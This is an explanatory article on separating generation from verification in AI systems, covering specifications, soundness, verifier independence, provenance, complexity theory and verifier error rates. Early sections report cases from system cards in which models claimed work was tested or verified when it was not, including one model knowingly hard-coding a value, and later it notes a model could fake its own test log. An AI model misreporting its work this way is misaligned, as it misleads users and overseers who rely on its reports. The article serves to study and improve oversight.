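# Separating generation from verification in AI systems: checking, provenance and trust

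## What does it mean to separate generation from verification?

Separating generation from verification means that one process produces an output, such as an answer, a program, a proof or a factual claim, and a different process decides whether to accept it. The practice is much older than AI. Auditors examine accounts that other people kept, and referees review other people's papers. It now matters for AI because systems built on language models produce work faster than people can read it, often with a claim that it is correct.

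Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the technical report accompanying the model's release) describes one such assurance. A user had asked the model to rebuild a revenue report. Claude edited the workflow behind it, ran a type-check and several other checks that don't execute the code, and replied that the change was "verified end-to-end". It had never run the workflow, which failed when the user immediately ran it. In a sample of 886 working sessions, Anthropic counted 16 in which Claude reported work as done or verified when it was not.

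The assurance had some value, since the checks did take place and would have exposed a badly formed workflow. But a check is evidence about a fault only if the fault would have changed its result, and none of these checks could detect a runtime error. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a worse case. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, edited an internal research draft to describe an equation as computed and verified, although OpenAI says the model knew this was untrue. The script had assigned the expected value directly instead of computing it from the integral. In both cases, someone who has only the reply cannot distinguish the claim from one that follows a thorough check.

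### Generator, verifier and specification

A *generator* produces a candidate output. A *verifier*, which may be a model, a program, a person or an institution, accepts or rejects it. The verifier needs a *specification*, an exact statement of what the output must satisfy, because "verified" means little without one. Claude's workflow met the specification "the types match" but failed "the workflow runs", which was the one the user cared about.

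Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, set this out for software in logical notation. Let $R$ be what the people paying for the program need, $S$ the written specification, $W$ the assumptions about the environment in which the program will run, and $P$ the program. A correct development satisfies two conditions:

$$P \models S \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \wedge W \models R$$

The program $P$ must satisfy the specification $S$, and the specification together with the assumptions must guarantee that the need is met. A verifier that compares $P$ with $S$ can establish only the first condition. If the specification omits a requirement, a program can pass every check and still not meet the need. The standard on this subject from the engineering association IEEE (2025) covers both whether a product conforms to its requirements, which engineers usually call verification, and whether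 it satisfies its intended use, which they usually call validation.

### The two errors of a verifier

A verifier can accept something wrong or reject something right. The vocabulary for these errors comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser and colleagues formalised in the 1980s. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the theory as one in which a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier questions the prover before deciding whether to accept it. *Soundness* means the verifier does not accept false claims, or does so only with a small, stated probability. *Completeness* means it accepts every true claim that comes with a proper proof.

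*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) gives both properties as bounds on error. Write $\delta$ for the completeness error and $\varepsilon$ for the soundness error. Then:

- for every true claim, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least $1-\delta$;
- for every false claim, no prover of any kind gets it to accept with probability above $\varepsilon$.

Completeness covers only a prover that follows the rules, while soundness has to hold even against a prover that chooses its strategy to deceive. A sound verifier therefore does not have to assume that the prover is honest. In the protocols of *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, $\varepsilon$ is below $2^{-23}$, about one in eight million.

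A verifier can be complete by accepting everything or sound by rejecting everything, but it needs both properties to be useful. How much of each error to tolerate depends on the work. A wrongly rejected essay has to be redrafted, while a wrongly accepted change to a payment system may charge customers twice.

The guarantees above are theorems about a fixed algorithm that carries out each step exactly, and no such theorem covers a language model used as a verifier. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that when a subject is near the limit of the model's competence, the model can raise spurious objections to good answers or miss the flaw in a bad argument. Soundness and completeness are therefore matters of degree for such a verifier, and they have to be measured.

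### How a language model generates, and how it verifies

A language model is a very large mathematical function with fixed numerical parameters, called *weights*, which its developer sets by training it on text. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. Software selects one, often at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again. The sequence so far, called the model's *context*, holds the instructions, the user's question, any tool results and everything the model has already written.

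A model generates the sentence "I have tested this" in the same loop as the work it describes, and nothing in that loop prevents the sentence from appearing when no test took place. Tools help to some extent, because when a model calls for a test run, the surrounding software runs the test and puts the real result in the context. However, the model's account of that result is still generated text.

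To turn a model into a verifier, a developer writes a different prompt. It contains the specification, the candidate output and a request for a verdict in a fixed form that an ordinary program can read, such as "accept" or "reject" or a score. In an example from an Anthropic engineering article on long-running coding agents, an engineer wanted a model to grade web page designs. "Is this design beautiful?" proved hard to answer consistently, so the prompt named four criteria (design quality, originality, craft and functionality) and included sample gradings with the scores broken down. The evaluator also had a browser tool to click through the live page. In a later version for whole applications, each criterion had a threshold, and the work failed if any score fell below it. The early evaluator would identify real faults but approve the work anyway, so the engineer read the logs, looked for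 verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote the prompt over several rounds.

Anthropic's count of 16 sessions in 886 also depends on a model acting as a verifier. Claude identified the problem cases in the transcripts using two classification prompts, so any errors it made could affect the count.

### Degrees of separation

"A separate verifier" can mean anything from a second paragraph in the same reply to an outside laboratory. The table orders these arrangements by how much they usually separate generation from verification.

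| Who or what verifies | What this removes | What may remain in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same reply | Nothing | Context, weights, training, method, incentive |
| Same model, later turn of the conversation | Only the need to judge an unfinished answer | Context, weights, training, method, incentive |
| Same model, fresh context | Shared context | Weights, training, method, incentive |
| Different model | Shared weights, and part of the shared training | Much of the training data, method, incentive |
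| Program or proof checker | Shared training and shared method | Specification, incentive |
| Different party with different interests | Shared incentive | Any models, tools or specification that both parties use |

When a model checks its answer within the same reply, it reaches its verdict from a context that already contains the answer and the reasoning behind it, including any misreading of the question. More generally, *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) notes that a process that verifies itself may contain an error that makes it wrongly assert its own correctness. In a later turn, the user can ask the model to look for mistakes in the finished text, but the old reasoning remains in the context.

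A fresh context is a new session in which the verifier sees the output without the conversation or reasoning that produced it. Sion and April point out that a builder works from its own interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the builder's program and tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. One of their sample requirements is that users can read only the documents they own, which leaves open whether an administrator may read everything. A builder that assumes administrators may do so will write code that permits it and tests that expect it, and every test will pass. A second agent avoids this assumption only if it does not pick it up from the builder's rationale, tests or code. Sion and April therefore have their verifier write its first tests from the specification and the program's public interface, before it sees the code. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*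 (2026) does not count a coding agent's evidence about its own work and requires a separate agent to repeat every check from a clean state.

Changing the model removes the shared weights, but how much else it removes is less obvious. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, lists what two AI systems may have in common, from training data and model ancestry to the tools around them, and observes that models from different vendors typically learned from overlapping public text. He treats independence as a property of a pair. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the generator makes an error on task $x$, and $t(x)$ the probability that the verifier misses that error. If the two fail independently on any given task, the share of tasks on which an error gets through is

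$$P_{\text{esc}} = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

Multiplying the average error rates of the generator and the verifier leaves out their covariance, so it underestimates undetected errors when both systems tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose that half the tasks are easy, and neither system fails on them. On the hard half, the generator errs 20% of the time and the verifier misses half of the errors. The average rates are 10% and 25%, which multiply to 2.5%, but 5% of tasks actually end in an undetected error. Some overlap in failures would exist between any two verifiers, including human ones, because hard tasks are hard for everyone, and shared training increases it.

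A program or proof checker works differently from a generative model. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an AI agent proposes code and annotations stating what the code should do, but does not judge whether they are correct. A tool called GNATprove tries to prove mathematically that the code meets its annotations, and tests against existing software such as OpenSSL cover behaviour outside the proofs. A fluent explanation has no effect on such a tool, but a wrong specification can lead it to accept incorrect code. *SafeDSE* (2026) describes a tool that designs safety-critical computer systems and has a verifier that shares no code with the part that produces the designs. Both parts still read the same description of the problem, so an error in it misleads both, and each safety argument the tool writes states this dependence as an assumption.

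The last step is to separate the verifier's interests from the builder's. The US National Academies describe an independent software verification team as one that is free to work without interference, and warn that deadlines and tight budgets can push managers to cut verification just when it is needed. Sion and April apply this idea to AI agents. The builder's control loop should not start, configure or stop the verifier, and the verifier's objective should not depend on the builder's success, because a verifier rewarded for passing results has the same incentive as the builder.

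Taking one of these steps does not guarantee the others. Two companies with separate management and funding may license the same model, and Ghanem argues that they then meet the usual standard of independence but have the same blind spots. A developer who runs a proof checker on its own product has changed the method but still has the same incentive. Anyone who calls a verifier independent should say in which respect.

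### Correctness, origin and trust

Verification means checking whether an output is correct. *Provenance* concerns where the output came from. *PROV-DM*, a data model from W3C, the web's main standards body, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing. Trust concerns whose word a reader accepts on either question. People often treat the answer to one of these questions as the answer to another, and a signature makes this especially tempting.

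The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching signed records of origin to images, videos and documents. Software that reads the record can establish that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA states that provenance alone cannot show whether the content is true.

A correction in *The New York Times*, which Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, shows how the answers to questions about origin, correctness and trust can differ. The newspaper had attributed a remark to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives. The words were an AI tool's summary of his views, which the tool had presented as a quotation and the reporter had not checked. If the newspaper had signed the article, the signature would have correctly shown that it came from the *Times*, but the quotation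 would still have been false. Readers relied on the newspaper, which relied on its reporter, who relied on the tool. Conversely, an anonymous proof from a source that nobody trusts is still correct if every step holds, and a reader with a sound verifier doesn't need to know who wrote it.

Another session in Anthropic's system card shows the difference between where a claim came from and whether it is correct. Claude had written in a test report that a new system for storing credentials could confuse one customer's tokens with another's. When the user asked for proof, the session created for the test turned out to contain no events. The finding had not come from a test, though the flaw could still have been real. *SafeDSE* guards against mistaking untested claims for tested ones by having its verifier write a record for every check, and its safety arguments treat a missing record as a failed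 check. These records help only if the generator cannot write to them, because a model that could edit its own log could add a record of a test that never ran.

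## When is verifying an answer easier than producing it?

Multiplying 83 by 97 takes a minute on paper. Finding those two factors from their product, 8,051, takes longer, because the obvious method is to try each prime in turn and 83 is the twenty-third. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get larger. A computer can multiply two primes of several hundred digits in a split second, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover such primes from their product. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security of the internet depends on problems of this kind.

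A Sudoku has the same asymmetry on a smaller scale. The solver tries many digits against many constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and comparing it with the starting digits.

Both checks need more than a bare answer. Someone told only that 8,051 is not prime, or that a puzzle has a solution, still has to search. The factor 83 and the completed grid are *certificates*, extra material supplied with an answer to make it easy to verify. Often only one of the two possible answers has a certificate. A completed grid proves that a Sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would prove, for puzzles of every size, that there is no solution.

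### What nobody has proved

Computer scientists express the asymmetry with two classes of yes-or-no questions, P and NP (Aaronson, 2017, *P ?= NP*). P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning in at most as many steps as the length of the question raised to some fixed power. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every question in P is also in NP. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P.

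*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that any verifier can serve as a generator if you propose candidates, test each one, and stop when one passes. The extra computation needed to produce an answer rather than verify one is therefore the computation the search takes. A Sudoku with fifty empty cells has $9^{50}$ possible fillings, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$. If P equals NP, there is a general method for finding solutions without a search on anything like that scale.

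Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it, and papers on language models sometimes claim otherwise. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, write that for many problems finding a solution is "provably harder than checking one", citing the papers from the early 1970s that laid out the question. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) asserts that Sudoku and 3SAT "require exponential solving time". (3SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them.)

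The belief rests mainly on experience. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives two reasons for it, though it counts neither as a proof. Many people have looked for a fast algorithm for satisfiability problems such as 3SAT and failed, and such an algorithm would also solve every other problem in NP.

A related belief has already turned out to be wrong. The exponential-time hypothesis, which dates from 1999, held that every algorithm for 3SAT with $n$ variables needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. In October 2026 OpenAI proved it false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time

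$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

where $m$ is the number of conditions. The exponent grows a little more slowly than $n$, so 3SAT does not require exponential time in the strict sense, although the algorithm is still far from polynomial.

A month later Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that this leaves P versus NP open because circuits restricted to algebra could be much weaker than general computation. He considers an answer "far out of reach for man or machine".

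A proof that P and NP differ would concern only the hardest cases as problems grow. It would not rule out fast solutions to problems of fixed size, such as a newspaper Sudoku, which software solves at once. It also would not show that factoring is hard, because factoring may be easier than the hardest problems in NP.

The gap in difficulty between producing and verifying an answer has to be measured for language models. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, models verified Sudoku, 3SAT and two sets of mathematics problems unusually well relative to how well they solved them, and filtering answers with a verifier helped more on these tasks. The paper contrasts them with matrix multiplication, which it describes as offering the verifier no shortcut. A program, however, can use a randomised test to check a matrix product without recomputing it, but a model that works through the matrices in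 text does not benefit from this unless it runs the test.

### Computational, factual and aesthetic gaps

The *generation-verification gap* is the difference between how well a system verifies answers to a class of questions and how well it produces them. Davidson and colleagues distinguish at least three kinds. The *computational* gap is between solving a puzzle and checking the solution. The *factual* gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. A model may confirm that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it can name the capital, partly because confirming means choosing between two words, while naming means producing a sequence of tokens from the whole vocabulary. The *aesthetic* gap is between recognising great prose and writing it.

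The gap between generating and verifying is hardest to measure on aesthetic tasks because people disagree about what is good. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate on tasks with such disagreement. If one reader accepts a poem and another rejects it, either verdict contradicts one of them. A model's approximate judgement can still raise the average quality of the poems it selects, but it can't guarantee that any particular poem is good.

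Facts have right answers, and researchers can also trace them to particular training sentences, which is why Davidson and colleagues chose them for their experiments. Take a fact with subject $x$ (France), relation $r$ (capital) and correct answer $y^*$ (Paris), and let $\tilde y$ be a plausible wrong answer. For a model $m$, the generation utility is the average probability of producing the correct answer:

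$$U_G = \mathbb{E}\left[P_m(y^* \mid x, r)\right]$$

For verification, suppose that users propose a wrong answer with probability $\alpha$. The verification utility combines the probability of accepting correct answers with that of rejecting wrong ones:

$$U_V = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\alpha)\,P_m(\text{accept} \mid x, r, y^*) + \alpha\,P_m(\text{reject} \mid x, r, \tilde y)\right]$$

A verifier can score well on this measure while knowing nothing. If only one proposal in ten is wrong, accepting everything earns 0.9. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of always guessing the likelier label:

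$$U_V' = U_V - \max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)$$

With this correction, a verifier that accepts everything scores zero. When half the proposals are wrong, the correction subtracts 0.5, the score of a coin flip. The result also depends on which wrong answers the verifier checks, since a plausible one like "London" is harder to reject than "Banana".

### How models learn, forget and update facts

To control what the models had read, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten paraphrases of each and trained models only on those sentences, not on the test questions. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

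In the first phase, acquisition, every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For a time, a model could recognise the cure well above chance but almost never name it. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi-4 model. The training loss, the error measure developers watch during training, fell steadily and did not reveal the gap.

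In the second phase, training continued on about a thousand unrelated sentences drawn from Wikipedia facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher level in the larger models.

In the third phase, updating, the researchers replaced the original answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models switched to producing the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the old and new answers. Davidson and colleagues call this a *multi-verse* state. The cause is fairly clear, since no training sentence said that the old answer was now wrong. News reports often leave this out too. An article about a new chief executive may not say that the previous one no longer holds the job. A model that verifies such claims from memory may therefore confirm an outdated one, even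 if it would give the current answer when asked directly.

The researchers then looked for the same patterns in the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, the flagship models of early 2026. They could not control these models' training data, so they chose facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. The false versions were close to the truth, with prices changed by up to 2% and scores by up to ten points.

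With very little coverage, models could neither produce nor verify a fact. With more, they could verify it but not reliably produce it, and with enough they did both well. Models reached that last stage for earlier years on share prices than on basketball scores, and never fully reached it on lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. These results fit an earlier finding by Song and colleagues, who saw no gap between producing and verifying answers on a benchmark of general-knowledge questions. The model they tested may have read those facts often enough to do both well.

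The averages over the three datasets, with half the proposals false, were as follows.

| Model | Produces the fact ($U_G$) | Verifies it ($U_V$) | Accepts correct | Rejects false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
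| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.56 |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens in smaller models, but here they measure it as $U_V - U_G$, without correcting for guessing. On that measure GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, 0.39, but only because it produces nothing correct, and it verifies worse than chance. It often declined to answer when asked for a fact, but no model in the test ever declined to verify one.

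Letting the models reason more before they answered barely changed how often they produced the right fact, but it made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

One test for the multi-verse state in these models used weekly song charts. The models rejected a song less often if it had held the same rank a week earlier or later than if it was picked at random from the top ten. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because Gemini 3 Flash confused the week in question with past and future weeks about equally often. That could reflect ordinary trouble dating chart positions rather than an old fact surviving an update.

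### When verifying costs as much, or more

For some tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the sum usually means doing the addition again. For other tasks, checking takes more work. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

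Wei also says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, although building it took engineers years. This is true only if "works properly" is defined loosely. A visitor can see that photographs load but not whether the site exposes private accounts to strangers.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence for a reversal in language models, though it is now mainly of historical interest. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. The models wrote their own responses, which human raters judged, and then had to pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing and worse than people at picking. GPT-4 also wrote a story in which friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story contained only one design.

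These comparisons are with people, so they don't show that the models were worse at verifying than at generating in absolute terms. They also show that verifying gets much harder when the errors are subtle. When GPT-4 had to choose the right summary of an article, it scored 100% when the wrong summaries were on unrelated subjects and 19% when they were subtly wrong. A generator can write whichever acceptable summary is easiest, but a verifier has to judge whatever summaries it is given, including wrong ones that look right.

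*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes verification as typically easier than generation, but cites an experiment in which models were better at writing test assertions for software than at telling which assertions were correct.

Some mathematical results are easy to check. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, discovered with Claude Fable 5. The counterexample is a specific set of polynomials, which computer algebra can test. No single example could have proved the conjecture if it had been true. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program can test.

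Even when there is an object to test, the test may not establish whether the answer is correct. One earlier benchmark accepts a formula if it matches a numerical value to high precision, which is evidence for the formula but not a proof. Another benchmark's organisers removed two problems because their verification programs could miss correct solutions, and estimate that 10–40% of the benchmark's problems have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom instead ask for a formal proof of each conjecture or of its negation. The proof serves as the certificate, but the generator has to do the extra work of writing it.

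### Does ease of verification decide what AI learns?

Wei argues that how easily developers can train AI to do a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, and calls this "verifier's law". The reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a verifier scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Wei lists five properties that help:

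- people agree on what a good solution is;
- verification takes seconds;
- many verifications can run at once;
- the score closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- the score ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy argued that verifiability is the best predictor of what AI will learn, because it determines how much a model can practise (quoted in Willison, 2025). Progress since then has broadly fit this claim. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) finds recent gains concentrated in mathematics with checkable answers, code with tests, and formal proofs.

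The same paper estimates how many more candidates a system needs when its score tracks quality badly. Suppose the system generates several candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score has correlation $\rho$ with true quality, the system needs about $N^{1/\rho^2}$ candidates to match a perfect verifier choosing among $N$. With $\rho = 0.5$, the exponent is 4, so the system needs about 10,000 candidates to match a perfect verifier choosing among 10.

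Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that benchmarks without the properties that make verification easy tend not to become popular, so the sample contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which the law could fail. No one has a scale for measuring verifiability either, so the claim that the relationship is "proportional" can't be tested.

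People can also make answers easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers automatically, reports that most tasks collected from real use come without a verifier. Preparing verifiers is also prone to error. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the system's verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official verifiers more often accepted wrong ones.

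Better models can also make a task more verifiable. In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a blog post from August 2026, almost every attempt to reproduce an experiment failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, rose steadily from GPT-3.5 onward. Before models could produce partial solutions, the task looked unsuited to automatic rewards because there was little difference between attempts for a verifier to score.

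Factoring large numbers shows why fast, exact verification is not enough for learning. Everyone agrees on what a factor is, and a computer can test millions of guesses without error. But a wrong guess scores zero however close it is to a prime factor. Wei suggests averaging pass-or-fail results over many problems to get a smoother score, but if the model factors none of the numbers, the average is also zero and training has nothing to reinforce.

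## What does approval mean when the verifier makes mistakes?

A verifier that checks a proposed factor of 8,051 by division never approves a wrong one, but most verifiers of AI output make mistakes. The probability that an approved output is correct then depends on how often the verifier approves wrong outputs, how often it rejects correct ones, and how often the generator is right.

### The same verifier on easier and harder problems

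Let the *base rate* $p$ be the share of the generator's outputs that are correct before any verification. The *true positive rate* $T$ is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, and the *false positive rate* $F$ is the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. Out of everything the generator produces, the verifier accepts a fraction $pT$ that is correct and a fraction $(1-p)F$ that is not. *Precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are correct, is therefore

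$$\text{precision} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. The generator gets half of the easier problems right, but only 5% of the harder ones.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Easier problems ($p = 0.5$) | Harder problems ($p = 0.05$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 450 | 45 |
| Wrong but accepted | 100 | 190 |
| Precision | 82% | 19% |
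| Correct but rejected | 50 | 5 |
| Share of rejected answers that are correct | 11% | 0.7% |

With the same $T$ and $F$, about four in five approvals are right on the easier problems, but only about one in five are right on the harder ones. Someone who trusts a verifier on routine work should therefore trust its approvals less on difficult work, although its rejections are more reliable there.

Equivalently, an approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $T/F$, which is 4.5 here. To reach 90% precision on the harder problems, the odds have to go from 1:19 to 9:1, a factor of 171. With $T$ at 0.9, $F$ must fall from 20% to about 0.5%. With $F$ still at 20%, raising $T$ to 1 would only bring precision to 21%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same effect for training data, where a weaker generator leads to a larger share of wrong solutions among those that pass.

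Google DeepMind ran into this problem in December 2025, when it ran a mathematics agent on 700 conjectures of Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that the agent's built-in verifier passed 212 answers. Mathematicians could grade 200 of these as right or wrong, and found 137 (68.5%) fundamentally flawed. If all the answers that did not pass were wrong, the base rate was about 9% and the false positive rate about 22%, close to the example above. Precision also depends on the specification. Only 13 of the 63 correct answers addressed the problem Erdős had intended, so by that standard precision was 6.5%.

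In practice $T$ and $F$ also vary with the problem, so predictions based on average rates can be wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used average rates to predict the gain on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, from judging each answer by a majority vote of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict. Each verdict came from one of eight model judges, picked at random. With 64 candidate answers per question, the predicted gain was 10 points, but the actual gain was 4.8.

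### Sampling until the verifier accepts

*Verifier gain* is precision minus the base rate:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F} - p$$

In the example, the gain is 32 percentage points on the easier problems and 14 on the harder ones. If the generator were already right 95% of the time, the gain would be less than 4 points, because there would be few errors to remove. A verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate produces no gain.

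A system can try to do better by generating a new answer each time the verifier rejects one. But if the attempts are independent, an accepted answer is correct with the same probability whether it came first or fiftieth. Iyengar gives the probability of submitting a correct answer within $N$ attempts as

$$S_N = \frac{pT}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = pT + (1-p)F$$

The fraction is the precision, and the bracket is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one answer. On a problem with $p = 0.05$, the success rate with the example verifier is 4.5% with one attempt, 17.8% with ten and 19.1% with a hundred. A hundred attempts include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, yet the system usually submits a wrong one. It stops after 4.3 attempts on average, while with a perfect verifier it would need 20.

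The result is worse if the difficulty is uneven. Suppose the generator always solves 5% of the problems and never solves the rest. Each attempt at an unsolvable problem has a 20% chance of acceptance, so the system eventually submits a wrong answer to all of them, and accuracy falls back to 5%. Real benchmarks are somewhere in between. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

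*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared the improvement predicted by verifier gain with the actual improvement from resampling for 144 generator-verifier pairs. The two correlated much more strongly when the generator had up to ten attempts than when it had three, as expected, since verifier gain predicts the improvement in the limit of many attempts.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the unit tests from two benchmarks of short Python tasks as verifiers, then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of hidden tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and an accepted program also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests did not expose this mistake because they contained only whole numbers. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often, so some weaker models could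 not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they tried.

Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the harm of accepting a wrong program against the benefit of accepting a correct one. When the harm was four times the benefit, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computation cost nothing. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, and a program accepted on the remaining tasks is more likely to be wrong. When the harm was large enough relative to the benefit, it was best to make no attempts.

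Later work confirms the ceiling and refines it. Iyengar measured $F$, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, and found that it rises with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on one of the same benchmarks. This is compatible with the 2024 result because a strong model writes far fewer wrong programs. Because $F$ depends on the generator, a team should measure its verifier's error rates again whenever it changes the generator.

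If the verifier gives a score instead of a verdict, a stricter threshold may raise the ceiling on accuracy. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that accuracy depends on how $T$ and $F$ fall together as the threshold rises. In the example, a threshold with $T = 0.3$ and $F = 0.18\%$ would give the same 90% precision on the harder problems as $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.5\%$, but would need 60 attempts on average instead of 20. They also prove that results with little computation do not reveal the limit. On one school mathematics question, several verifiers gave almost identical accuracy with up to three candidates, but their accuracy diverged with more.

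A better verifier also raises the accuracy a system can reach. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined many weak verifiers, weighting each by its estimated accuracy. This brought Llama 3.3 70B to an average of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, still below what it would reach with a perfect verifier.

### Choosing the best of N candidates

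Many systems don't accept or reject answers one at a time. They generate $N$ candidates and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* proves how much an imperfect score achieves if the score $P$ and the true quality $G$ follow a joint normal distribution. Measure both in standard deviations from their averages, and let $r$ be their correlation. Then

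$$G = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is random noise independent of the score. Picking the candidate with the highest $P$ does not favour high or low values of $Z$, so the noise averages zero in the winner:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{winner}}] = r\,\mathbb{E}[\max P]$$

An imperfect score captures a fraction $r$ of the gain from a perfect score, which has $r = 1$. Using a perfect score to choose among 100 candidates gives one about 2.5 standard deviations better than a random pick, compared with about 1.25 for a score with $r = 0.5$. The $N^{1/r^2}$ rule for matching a perfect score holds only for very large $N$. With $r = 0.5$, matching a perfect choice among 10 candidates takes about 570 candidates, not the 10,000 the rule gives.

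Outside the normal model, a score's correlation can overstate or understate the fraction of the possible gain it captures. In one of the paper's experiments with small programs, a score with a correlation of about 0.5 captured only 0.32 of the possible gain among 4,096 candidates. Language-model judges with a correlation of about 0.12 captured 0.74 among 32 candidates, because they ranked the top candidates well. In a simpler experiment, a score based only on a program's length and instructions led to better choices as the number of candidates grew to about 512, but by 2,048 the chosen programs passed only 10% of their test cases, compared with 83% for programs chosen by running them.

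Best-of-N depends on the very top of the score range. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, as Gui, Shao and colleagues point out in *Whether or Where?* (2026). A score can be accurate on average and still be wrong there. They analyse the case in which quality has an upper limit and the score is quality plus an independent error. As $N$ grows:

- with normally distributed errors, the winner's quality approaches the best possible;
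- with Laplace errors, which are large more often, it levels off below the best;
- with heavy-tailed errors, where huge errors are more common still, it eventually falls back to that of a random pick.

When the verifier's errors are heavy-tailed, an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality. Even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N worse than picking an answer at random if they vary most for the worst answers.

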